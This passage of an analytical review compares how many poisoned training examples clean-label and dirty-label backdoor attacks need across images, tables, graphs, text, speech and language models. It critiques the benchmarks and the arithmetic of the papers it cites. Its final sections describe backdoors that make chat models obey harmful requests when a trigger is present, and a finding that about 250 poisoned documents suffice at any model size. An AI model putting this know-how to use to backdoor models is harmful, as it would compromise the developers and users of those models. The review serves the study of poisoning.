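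Schwarzschild and colleagues also conclude that networks are much harder to poison when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for image classifiers, than with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Their results support this for only one of the two attacks they tested with both optimisers. With augmentation in every run, switching from Adam to SGD cut the success rate of convex polytope from 37% to 12% but raised that of feature collision from 42% to 51%. The optimiser can't explain the drop in the two backdoor attacks' success, since both used SGD from the start.

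The hidden-trigger attack's success rate falls most when the victim's network changes, because its poisons match the features of one particular network. Tightening the perturbation bound lowers the rate only slightly, which agrees with the small effect Saha and colleagues measured. The exact drop is unclear because the paper gives the original bound as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, and one of its later comparisons uses a starting success rate of 59% instead of 69%.

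The bound weakens the label-consistent attack much more because it limits the trigger in the poisons as well as the distortion of the image. The trigger pattern also matters. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the label-consistent attack's patch with the hidden-trigger patch, shrunk to the same 3×3 size, success fell from 86% to 2% with the same number of poisons. *Checkerboard* found that the pattern matters similarly for triggers that cover the whole image.

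### The same poison rate on datasets of different sizes

In another experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the dataset poison rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, from 500 images with five poisons to all 50,000 images with 500 poisons.

| Training images | Poison count | Label-consistent | Hidden-trigger | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 6% | 26% | 100% |
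| 5,000 | 50 | 10% | 50% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4% | 56% | 76% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30% | 59% | 55% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68% | 62% | 43% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92% | 53% | 26% |

A label-consistent attack at a 1% poison rate can therefore succeed 4% or 92% of the time. Comparing a clean-label result on a small dataset with a dirty-label result on all of CIFAR-10 at the same poison rate would overstate how much keeping the labels correct weakens an attack.

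The poison count doesn't fully describe the budget either, so two attacks are only comparable if both the count and the dataset are the same. The convex polytope attack becomes weaker as the dataset grows, even though the number of poisons grows with it, perhaps because the extra clean images counteract the poisons. For the label-consistent attack, a larger dataset also means more training steps if the victim makes the same number of passes over the data, so the poison count alone may not explain the rise from 4% to 92%.

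The label-consistent results agree with those of Turner and colleagues, whose faint triggers failed with 75 poisons and worked with 300. The attack also starts to work at around 300 poisons here, with a similar bound on the trigger.

### The common test and its rules

Schwarzschild and colleagues then wrote one set of rules for all attacks. In the from-scratch test on CIFAR-10, the attacker may alter 500 images, 10% of the target class, by at most 8/255 per pixel. A backdoor attacker may use any 5×5 patch as the trigger. The attacker has a trained ResNet-18, while the victims train a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11 with augmentation. In the transfer test, the victim takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and retrains its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned.

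| Attack | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, transfer, known network | CIFAR-10, transfer, unknown network | Tiny-ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 1.00% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger | 2.67% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Witches' Brew (no trigger) | 26.00% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

The from-scratch scores for the two backdoor attacks are close to what an unpoisoned model would produce. If a clean CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies 5% to 10% of images and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 1% of images to any given wrong class.

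Some of the scores are also unreliable. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues list hidden-trigger scores of 0%, 4% and 1% for the three networks on the benchmark's leaderboard, but give the average as 2.67% instead of 1.67%. The paper's appendix gives lower transfer scores than its main table, such as 2% instead of 10% for the hidden-trigger attack on a known network. None of these errors would turn a failed attack into a successful one.

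Adding more poisons doesn't make the attacks effective in the transfer test. With 250 poisons, the number of images in the target class, the label-consistent attack had a success rate of 1% and the hidden-trigger attack 10%. At least for these two attacks, no clean-label budget in this test reaches 50% success, so R(50%) is undefined.

But the benchmark's rules make success harder for a visible trigger. The faintest trigger that Turner and colleagues used in training for their label-consistent attack changed pixels by 16, twice what the benchmark allows. The attacker may also use only a 5×5 patch, which appears to rule out the four-corner trigger they introduced to help the attack survive data augmentation. The hidden-trigger attack is at a disadvantage in the from-scratch test because it was designed for victims who keep most of a known network fixed.

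These rules would also hinder a dirty-label BadNets attack, because the 8/255 limit would make its patch almost invisible. The leaderboard lists no dirty-label attacks, so it doesn't show how much of the clean-label attacks' failure comes from the correct labels and how much from the limit on the trigger.

The benchmark checks only one test image per trial, whereas ASR normally covers all the triggered test images. If that image is chosen at random, the expected score equals the average ASR over many trials, so checking one image is less of a problem than it may seem. However, a score of 50% could come from an attack that always works for half the class pairs or from one that works half the time for every pair, and the difference matters to an attacker who can choose the classes.

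The 500-poison budget is generous for an attacker who relies on putting images online. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 images. Someone who controls one popular source might supply 10% of a class's images, but is unlikely to supply the half or more that some clean-label attacks need.

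### Sleeper Agent on the benchmark

Souri and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent with 500 poisons and measured an ASR of 78.84% on ResNet-18, 75.96% on MobileNetV2 and 86.60% on VGG11, for an average of 80.47%. In the same test, the label-consistent attack averaged 3.66% and the hidden-trigger attack 4.09%.

These numbers don't belong next to the 1.00% and 2.67% from 2021, because Souri and colleagues changed the rules. They allowed perturbations of 16/255 instead of 8/255 and measured success on 1,000 triggered images of the source class. At 8/255, Sleeper Agent reached only 37% on ResNet-18. The benchmark also gives the attacker just a ResNet-18, and when Souri and colleagues designed poisons on a single ResNet-18, success was 29% on MobileNetV2 and 32% on VGG11 even at 16/255. Taking those two figures as upper limits for the stricter bound gives

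(37% + 29% + 32%) / 3 ≈ 33%

as a rough ceiling for this version of the attack under the 2021 rules. The smaller 5×5 patch would probably lower the score further. An attacker who trained extra surrogates of other designs might do better. Even so, a score of 20% or 30% would be far above those of the two older backdoor attacks.

The looser bound barely helped those older attacks. The label-consistent attack's success rate was less than three points higher at 16/255 than at 8/255, so the bound can't be the only reason it failed. Sleeper Agent is less affected by augmentation, probably because Souri and colleagues include random image changes while designing the poisons. Sleeper Agent's success rate fell only from 85% to 70% when the victim also used mixup, a stronger form of augmentation that blends pairs of training images.

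The label-consistent attack shows how much these choices can change the equal-success ratio. Zeng and colleagues got 88% success with 25 dirty-label BadNets poisons under augmentation, so we can assume that BadNets needs 25 for 50% success.

- With a fully visible patch and no augmentation, Turner and colleagues needed at most 75 poisons on half of the classes, for a ratio of about 3.
- With augmentation and a faint trigger in all four corners, they needed about 300, for a ratio of about 12.
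- With the bound of 16/255 in the tests by Souri and colleagues, 500 poisons gave less than 5% on every network, so the ratio is above 20.

The higher ratios arise partly because the clean-label trigger is faint, while the dirty-label patch remains fully visible throughout. A dirty-label attacker with an equally faint patch would also need more than 25 poisons.

### Dirty and clean labels in the same toolkit

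To avoid these problems, researchers can run both kinds of attack with the same code, networks and poison rates. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a toolkit for this, *BackdoorBench*, which contains 20 attacks. They tested 12 of them on four datasets and four network designs, at dataset poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The 12 include the label-consistent attack and SIG, which are clean-label, and BadNets and the blended attack, which are dirty-label.

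Their article plots success rates at different budgets as curves, without listing the values, and refers readers to an online leaderboard for individual results. Without a defence, success mostly rises with the poison rate for both kinds of attack. But even with exact values, the choice of budgets limits how well the experiment can measure how many more poisons clean-label attacks need. On CIFAR-10, the smallest budget is 50 poisons. If BadNets needs only 25 for the same success rate, as Zeng and colleagues' results suggest, that number lies below the tested range, and the experiment can give only a lower bound on the ratio of clean-label to dirty-label poisons.

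BadNets may need more poisoned examples than that in this toolkit. Models usually learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, but Wu and colleagues found exceptions with BadNets, and they suspect that augmentation disrupts its small patch. Augmentation may therefore weaken dirty-label attacks too, in which case dividing a clean-label budget measured with augmentation by a dirty-label budget measured without it would give too high a ratio.

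For a clean-label attacker, the same dataset poisoning rate can also mean poisoning a very different share of the target class. The table shows this share for each rate. For GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, it is based on the average class size because the classes vary in size.

| Dataset | Classes | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
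| GTSRB | 43 | 4% | 22% | 43% | impossible | impossible |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10% | 50% | 100% | impossible | impossible |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 20% | 100% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

At the higher rates, the 1/k ceiling rules out clean-label attacks on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where a rate of 10% means poisoning every image in the target class. Wu and colleagues found that models poisoned with the label-consistent attack correctly classified 99% of a set of clean images at a 5% poison rate but 92% at 10%. They attribute the drop to a poorer fit to clean data at high poison rates. A simpler explanation is that the model had no unpoisoned images of the target class to learn from. Turner and colleagues saw a model fail to recognise clean images of the target class in that situation, which would reduce accuracy to about 90% on a balanced ten-class dataset.

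The January 2024 version of the *BackdoorBench* (2024) toolkit had 16 attacks and the July version has 20, but both report tests of the same 11,492 combinations of attack and defence. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) uses the toolkit to compare defences against eight attacks, of which only SIG keeps correct labels. The lowest poison rate in that comparison is 1%, or 500 images on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, so it leaves out the small numbers of poisoned images at which correct labels make the most difference.

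Testing both kinds of attack with the same procedure can still favour one of them. Selecting images that are hard for a model to classify greatly improves clean-label attacks but doesn't seem to help dirty-label ones. Wu and colleagues tested four dirty-label attacks and found that, at a 1% poison rate, selecting images at random generally worked better than selecting those for which the model's confidence in the correct label was lowest. At 10%, the selection method made little difference.

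*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* reports a larger effect. Applying its clean-label selection method to dirty-label attacks at a poison rate of 0.05% reduced the success of BadNets from 69.25% to 27.55% and that of the blended attack from 73.01% to 62.66%. (The text gives the dataset as CIFAR-10 and the table as CIFAR-100.) Using this method for both kinds of attack would understate how many more poisoned examples clean-label attacks need. A fair comparison should use the selection method that suits each attack.

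### Source classes, target classes and repeated runs

How researchers measure ASR can change the ratio even when the poisoned models are identical. Sleeper Agent reached 85% with 500 poisons on a single source class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so that is about 850 images. If the trigger fooled the model on no other class, the ASR over all nine non-target classes would be

850 / 9,000 ≈ 9%

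It would be unfair to judge an attack designed for one source class by the lower figure. But comparing the higher figure with an all-to-one BadNets result makes the clean-label attack look stronger, and the ratio smaller, than a matched test would. Saha and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their attack and BadNets on the same pairs of classes.

The choice of target class can bias the comparison in either direction. Turner and colleagues reached 50% success with 75 label-consistent poisons on only half of the CIFAR-10 classes, so someone who tested an easy class would report needing fewer poisons than someone who tested a hard one. Zeng and colleagues used the same single target class for every attack on a given dataset. This is fair if the class doesn't suit one attack better than another, but they would have to test more classes to find out.

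When Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether the pair of classes affects results, feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on a pair from its original paper and 92% on random pairs. Convex polytope scored 83% and 88%, a difference small enough to be chance. So in these two cases, the original papers had not used unusually easy pairs, and the differences were less dramatic than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest when they warn that results change "dramatically" with the pair. For backdoor attacks, the results by class from Turner and colleagues are better evidence that the target matters.

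A small number of runs doesn't favour either kind of attack by itself, but it makes the estimates less precise. Saha and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 15 points between class pairs. With that much variation, the standard error of an average over n independent pairs is 15/√n, or about 9 points for three pairs and 5 for ten. For the benchmark, where each of N trials either succeeds or fails, it is

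√(p·(1 − p)/N)

where p is the success rate. With 100 trials this is at most 5 points, so 100 trials with one image each are about as precise as ten trials that measure the ASR on a whole class. Zeng and colleagues averaged over three runs, but these all used the same target class, so the differences between runs can't show how much the result depends on the class.

Researchers who try several settings and publish the best one will, on average, overstate how well the attack works, and more so with fewer runs. In these comparisons, the newer attacks are mostly clean-label and the dirty-label attacks are mostly baselines from 2017, so this bias probably makes the published ratios too low.

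### Trigger strength at test time

Trigger strength at test time may affect the ratio more than any of the other differences. Turner and colleagues trained models with a faint four-corner trigger that changed pixels by 16, then tested them with both that trigger and a fully visible one. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the visible one succeeded nearly 100%.

The same number of poisoned examples can therefore give a 21% success rate with one test trigger and almost 100% with another. Two teams that train identical models can get very different equal-success budgets for s = 90% if one tests with a faint trigger and the other with a visible one.

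In their comparison, Zeng and colleagues list the largest change each trigger makes to a pixel. The values for BadNets and the blended attack are for the clean-label versions.

| Attack | In training | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 255/255 | 255/255 |
| Blended | 51/255 | 51/255 |
| Label-consistent | 16/255 | 255/255 |
| Hidden-trigger | 16/255 | 255/255 |
| Sleeper Agent | 16/255 | 255/255 |
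| Narcissus | 16/255 | 48/255 |

They point out that Narcissus uses the weakest trigger at test time and still succeeds most often. By the largest change to any one pixel, that is correct. But the Narcissus trigger covers the whole image and a patch covers only a small part of it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a 3×3 patch changes 27 of them. Measured as straight-line distance, the largest possible changes are

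Narcissus: 48 × √3,072 ≈ 2,660

3×3 patch: 255 × √27 ≈ 1,325

By this measure, the Narcissus trigger can be twice as strong as a small patch. An 8×8 patch, like the one Sleeper Agent uses, can reach about 3,530. Neither measure captures exactly how visible a trigger is to a person or how easily a model responds to it, so whether a trigger is "weaker at test time" depends on the measure used.

Dirty-label attackers can strengthen their triggers too, as the face-recognition experiments with the Hello Kitty pattern showed. Wu and colleagues tested the blended attack, which uses false labels, and the SIG attack, which uses correct ones, varying trigger strength separately in training and testing. They found that stronger test triggers generally worked better for both attacks.

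The comparison is biased when only one attack gets a stronger trigger at test time. Zeng and colleagues tripled the strength of the Narcissus trigger at test time but appear to have left the blended trigger at its training strength. With a stronger test trigger, the dirty-label blended attack might have exceeded its 78% success rate with 25 poisons, so comparing it with Narcissus may understate the disadvantage of keeping labels correct. Their two BadNets runs don't have this problem, since both used the same fully visible patch in training and at test time. The runs also used the same dataset, target class and poison count.

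## Comparisons on tables, graphs, text and language models

The ratios so far all come from images. With the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, a clean-label attack needed on the order of 100 times as many poisoned examples as a dirty-label attack to reach 90% success. Experiments on other kinds of data mostly show smaller gaps, but many of them tested too few poisoning budgets to reveal a large gap.

### Rows in a table

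In a table, each row is a training example and each column a feature. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* uses a trigger that changes a single column. The attacker sets it to

maximum + 0.1 × (maximum − minimum)

which no ordinary row contains. The main victims are three transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, adapted to tables.

CovType describes 581,000 plots of forest in seven classes. With TabNet, one of the three transformers, 37 rows were enough for a dirty-label attack, and the clean-label attack needed 121 for comparable results. The paper gives these budgets as 0.01% and nearly 2%, which look 200 times apart. But the first is a share of the whole training set and the second a share of the target class, which has 6,075 rows. If 37 rows are 0.01%, the training set has about 370,000 rows, or 61 times as many as the target class. Correcting for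 this gives

200 / 61 ≈ 3.3, and 121 / 37 ≈ 3.3

so the percentages agree with the counts, and the equal-success ratio is about 3.

HIGGS (particle physics) and LOAN (loan records) have two classes each. On both, the clean-label attack needed about twice the poisoning rate of the dirty-label attack. If the clean-label rate is again a share of the target class, and the classes are equal in size, both attacks need about the same number of poisoned rows, a ratio of about 1. If the classes are unequal, a trained classifier should still do at least as well as one that always predicts the larger class, so the larger class's share should be no higher than the model's accuracy. The lowest accuracy of any unpoisoned model was 66% on LOAN and 76% on HIGGS. The target class should therefore hold between 34% and 66% of the LOAN rows and between 24% and 76% of the HIGGS rows, which puts the ratio between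 0.7 and 1.3 for LOAN and between 0.5 and 1.5 for HIGGS. If the paper instead measured the clean-label rate as a share of the whole training set, the ratio is about 2.

The clean-label attack was less effective in other tests. SAINT, another transformer, often resisted it on datasets with more than two classes, although a one-column trigger was also fairly weak against SAINT with false labels. On CovType, the clean-label attack's success rate also rose slowly against XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and the reported rate was only 83%.

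### Nodes in a graph

In *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024) attacked models that classify the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Their clean-label attack finds the target-class node with the most connections and copies its largest feature values into other nodes of the class. For the dirty-label comparison, they put triggers on randomly chosen nodes and changed their labels. Both attacks poisoned 4% of the training nodes. The table averages the results over all target classes for two of the three models they tested.

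| Dataset | Training nodes | Poison count | GraphSAGE, clean labels | GraphSAGE, dirty labels | ChebNet, clean labels | ChebNet, dirty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | about 6 | 80% | 96% | 88% | 97% |
| CiteSeer | 120 | about 5 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| PubMed | 60 | about 2 | 76% | 82% | 89% | 93% |
| Flickr | 44,625 | about 1,785 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The poison counts are based on the assumption that the 4% refers to all training nodes. It can hardly refer to the target class, because the first three datasets have 20 training nodes per class, and 4% of 20 is less than one node.

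The gap is widest on Cora, where one target class gave 47.6% success with clean labels and 98.5% with dirty ones. Both attackers had the same budget, so these figures don't determine the ratio of poisoned nodes they would need for equal success. The experiment also couldn't have shown a large ratio, because the 1/k ceiling limits it to about 3 if a dirty-label attack needs six nodes and the class has 20. Choosing nodes at random slightly weakens the dirty-label attack, since about one in seven of its poisoned nodes on Cora already belongs to the target class.

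The near-tie on Flickr is even less informative. Its smallest class has 1,742 training nodes, so a budget of 1,785 lets the clean-label attacker poison the entire class. For the largest classes, much of the attack's success may come from the model's ordinary mistakes. The models classified fewer than half of the clean nodes correctly, and one class holds 42% of the training nodes. When Xing and colleagues put the trigger values in random positions, GraphSAGE still assigned 82.5% of triggered nodes to that class, but none to three of the smaller classes.

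### Text and speech

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested whether clean-label attacks are as weak on other datasets as Turner and colleagues had found them to be on CIFAR-10. Their triggers were a square of random pixels in images, one to four words in text, and a high-pitched tone of 20 to 80 milliseconds in one-second recordings of spoken words. They used the same triggers and poison counts for dirty-label and clean-label attacks.

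| Data | Poison counts | Largest count as a share of an average class | Dirty labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25–850 | 17% | 100% from 300 poisons | much better than on Fashion-MNIST |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 25–850 | 17% | 100% from 300 poisons | ineffective |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50–200 | 2% | improves with more poisons | fairly effective |
| AG News (news topics) | 250–1,000 | 4% | improves with more poisons | needs more poisons |
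| Speech, 10 words | 50–200 | 15% | almost perfect from 100 on one network | ineffective |
| Speech, 30 words | 137–547 | 44% | close to 100% in most runs on one network | ineffective |

Koffas and colleagues present most success rates as curves, which allow only rough lower bounds on the ratio of clean-label to dirty-label poisons needed. On Fashion-MNIST, 300 dirty-label poisons were enough for complete success and 850 clean-label ones were too few, so the ratio is above 2.8. In the ten-word speech test, it is above 2 by the same reasoning. The true ratios could be far higher, especially if the dirty-label attack needs fewer than 300 images. In the 30-word test, the clean-label attack failed even with nearly half of an average class poisoned, which leaves little room for a larger budget to succeed.

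The study also covers graphs, but its attackers relabel every poisoned graph or node, so those results can't show what correct labels cost.

### How well the content predicts the label

Koffas and colleagues suggest that clean-label attacks do better on IMDB because only a few words in a long review reveal whether the writer liked the film. In AG News, most words indicate the topic, so the model relies less on the trigger.

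The same idea could explain the small ratios on tables. In the two-feature model from earlier, a poison strengthens the trigger in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the poison's label. In a single step, a mislabelled cat therefore strengthened the trigger about twenty times as much as a typical airplane. But on LOAN, even good models classify only about two-thirds of rows correctly. If a correctly labelled row has p = 0.65 and a mislabelled one has p = 0.35, the first strengthens the trigger by 0.35λ and the second by 0.65λ, less than twice as much.

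This is a conjecture, and the evidence for it is mixed. CovType fits, since its models are more accurate than those on LOAN and its ratio is higher. Fashion-MNIST also fits, since its models were more accurate than those on CIFAR-10 and the clean-label attack did worse. Koffas and colleagues instead attribute that difference to the three colour channels of CIFAR-10, which give the trigger more information. But one of the speech networks was only about 90% accurate, similar to the better CIFAR-10 network in the same study, and the clean-label attack failed on it. On AG News, the attack did worse on the less accurate of the two networks.

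Model accuracy also doesn't explain why the ratio is only 3 on CovType, where TabNet is 94% accurate, but around 100 for the BadNets patch on equally accurate image models. The trigger may explain the difference, because a column value outside the normal range is easy to separate from ordinary data, as a one-pixel checkerboard is in photographs. Testing this would require running the clean-label attack on CovType with column values within the normal range as the trigger.

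### Choosing which texts to poison

If predictable content protects a model, a clean-label attacker should choose texts whose labels are hard to predict. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* tests this with four triggers: an inserted sentence, inserted nonsense words, a change of style and a change of syntax. The attacker trains a surrogate model and ranks the target-class texts by the probability the model gives to their correct label. The "Minimum" strategy poisons the texts with the lowest probability. Two other strategies choose texts with probabilities just above and just below 50%, respectively.

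The tests cover three datasets with two classes each and four victim models. The default is to poison 2% of the training set, which is 450 examples on IMDB, 138 on SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and 154 on HateSpeech. Over 48 combinations, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 42% with random texts, 68% with Minimum, and 55% and 53% with the other two strategies. The gains varied widely. For attacks that inserted nonsense words on IMDB, ASR rose from 6.5% to 93.9% against BERT, a common language model for classification, but stayed near 5% against RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

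Some of the average gain probably comes from failed training. In six of the 48 runs with random texts, the ASR was zero and the victim's accuracy on clean texts was either 49.9% on SST2 or 86.0% on HateSpeech. A model that gives every text the same label would produce these figures. Without those six combinations, the average ASR is 48% for random texts and still 68% for Minimum, so the gain falls from 25 points to about 20. The improvement is still large, but the tests included no dirty-label attacks, so it can't be converted into a ratio of clean-label to dirty-label poisoned examples.

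The attack's success also depends on the surrogate model used to choose which texts to poison. With the inserted-sentence trigger on IMDB, texts chosen with BERT gave a 90% success rate against RoBERTa, while texts chosen with an LSTM, an older type of network, gave 5%.

### Many classes with few examples

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) ran the label-consistent attack on images and videos. They always poisoned 30% of the target class and used a trigger covering 1% of the picture.

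| Data | Classes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 10 | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 100 | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 (larger images) | 10 | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 (videos) | 10 | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 (videos) | 101 | 1.1% |

Clean-label attacks are harder on datasets with many small classes, partly because each class has fewer images to poison. Thirty percent of a class is 1,500 images on CIFAR-10 but only 150 on CIFAR-100.

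In the video results, attack success falls from 47.2% on UCF-10 to 1.1% on UCF-101. UCF-10 consists of ten classes taken from UCF-101, so the class sizes, and with them the poison counts, should be similar. Success may fall because the trigger must overcome the features of 100 other classes instead of nine, or because the clean videos of those classes make up a larger share of training. These results don't test either explanation separately, and the ten classes in UCF-10 may also have been easier to attack.

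Zhao and colleagues raised success on UCF-101 to 82.2% with a computed trigger. They start with a model trained on clean videos and adjust a patch until it makes videos from all the other classes look like the target class to that model. They then distort the target-class videos and add the patch. The attacker needs the training data and the victim's network design. A patch computed this way may also fool an unpoisoned model, so some of the 82.2% may not come from the poisoning. All the attacks in this comparison use correct labels, so the results show how the clean-label attack weakens but not how much a dirty-label attack would.

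### What counts as a label in a language model

Developers fine-tune a language model, or adapt it after its main training, on examples that pair a prompt with a response. The response takes the place of the label. The model learns to predict it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the loss for a response y₁, y₂, … to a prompt x is

−Σ log p(y_i | x, y₁, …, y_(i−1))

A dirty-label poison contains the trigger and a response that is wrong for the prompt. For classification tasks, this is the same as before. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the attacker inserts trigger phrases into 3% of the prompts and changes their answers to the target class. In a chat model, the wrong response might be instructions for a crime when the model should have refused.

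A clean-label poison pairs the trigger with a response that a careful reviewer would accept. If the attacker wants the trigger to make a model comply with harmful requests, a clean-label poison could be a question about baking bread, with the trigger added, followed by a good recipe. The model would probably have given such an answer anyway, so, as with a recognisable airplane, training on the example does little to teach it the trigger.

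*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) studies "compliance-only" backdoors, which are hard to classify as clean-label or dirty-label because the poisoned response expresses agreement, such as the word "Sure", but contains no harmful content. A filter for harmful text would pass the response, but a reviewer who saw it after a harmful request might well object. The paper notes that earlier fine-tuning attacks often worked with tens of poisoned examples. This suggests how few examples can be enough, but calculating an equal-success ratio would require putting the same trigger on acceptable and unacceptable responses and varying the number of each.

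### A near-constant number of documents

The largest experiments on poison counts were done on pretraining, the main training stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models saw more clean text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each poisoned document had a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

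The researchers trained 72 models, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and running each setup three times. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the model's output is less predictable. A rise above 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents were too few. The smallest sufficient number is therefore between 101 and 250.

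The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. If success depended on the poison rate, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest, or about 5,400. Applying a small model's poison rate to a large model can therefore greatly overestimate how many documents an attacker needs.

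A second set of experiments tested a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. But the model needed more of them when many appeared in the same training step. The researchers suspect that it must take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, so the number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training that follows them.

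The same pattern held when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. For a given number of poisons, adding more harmless examples made little difference to the attack success rate. But for every poison, the fine-tuning data also contained one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. These refusals help the model learn to obey harmful requests only when the trigger is present, and an attacker who only contributes poisons can't count on the data including them.

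The gibberish and the harmful answers are equivalent to false labels. The German text is less clear-cut, since a web page that changes language could be genuine. None of the three attacks was tested with both correct and incorrect responses, so the near-constant count doesn't show how many more poisoned examples correct responses would require.

The number of poisoned examples needed may not stay nearly constant across model sizes for clean-label attacks. When the target response is random tokens, the probability p that a model gives it is close to zero at any size, so each poison has about the same effect on a small model as on a large one. That could be one reason why the number barely changes. Larger models usually predict ordinary text better, including the correct responses in clean-label poisons. If p rises with model size, each clean-label poison teaches the trigger less, and the number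 needed could grow even though the dirty-label number stays the same. But larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could cancel the effect. Training models of several sizes with the same trigger on correct responses would show which effect is stronger.
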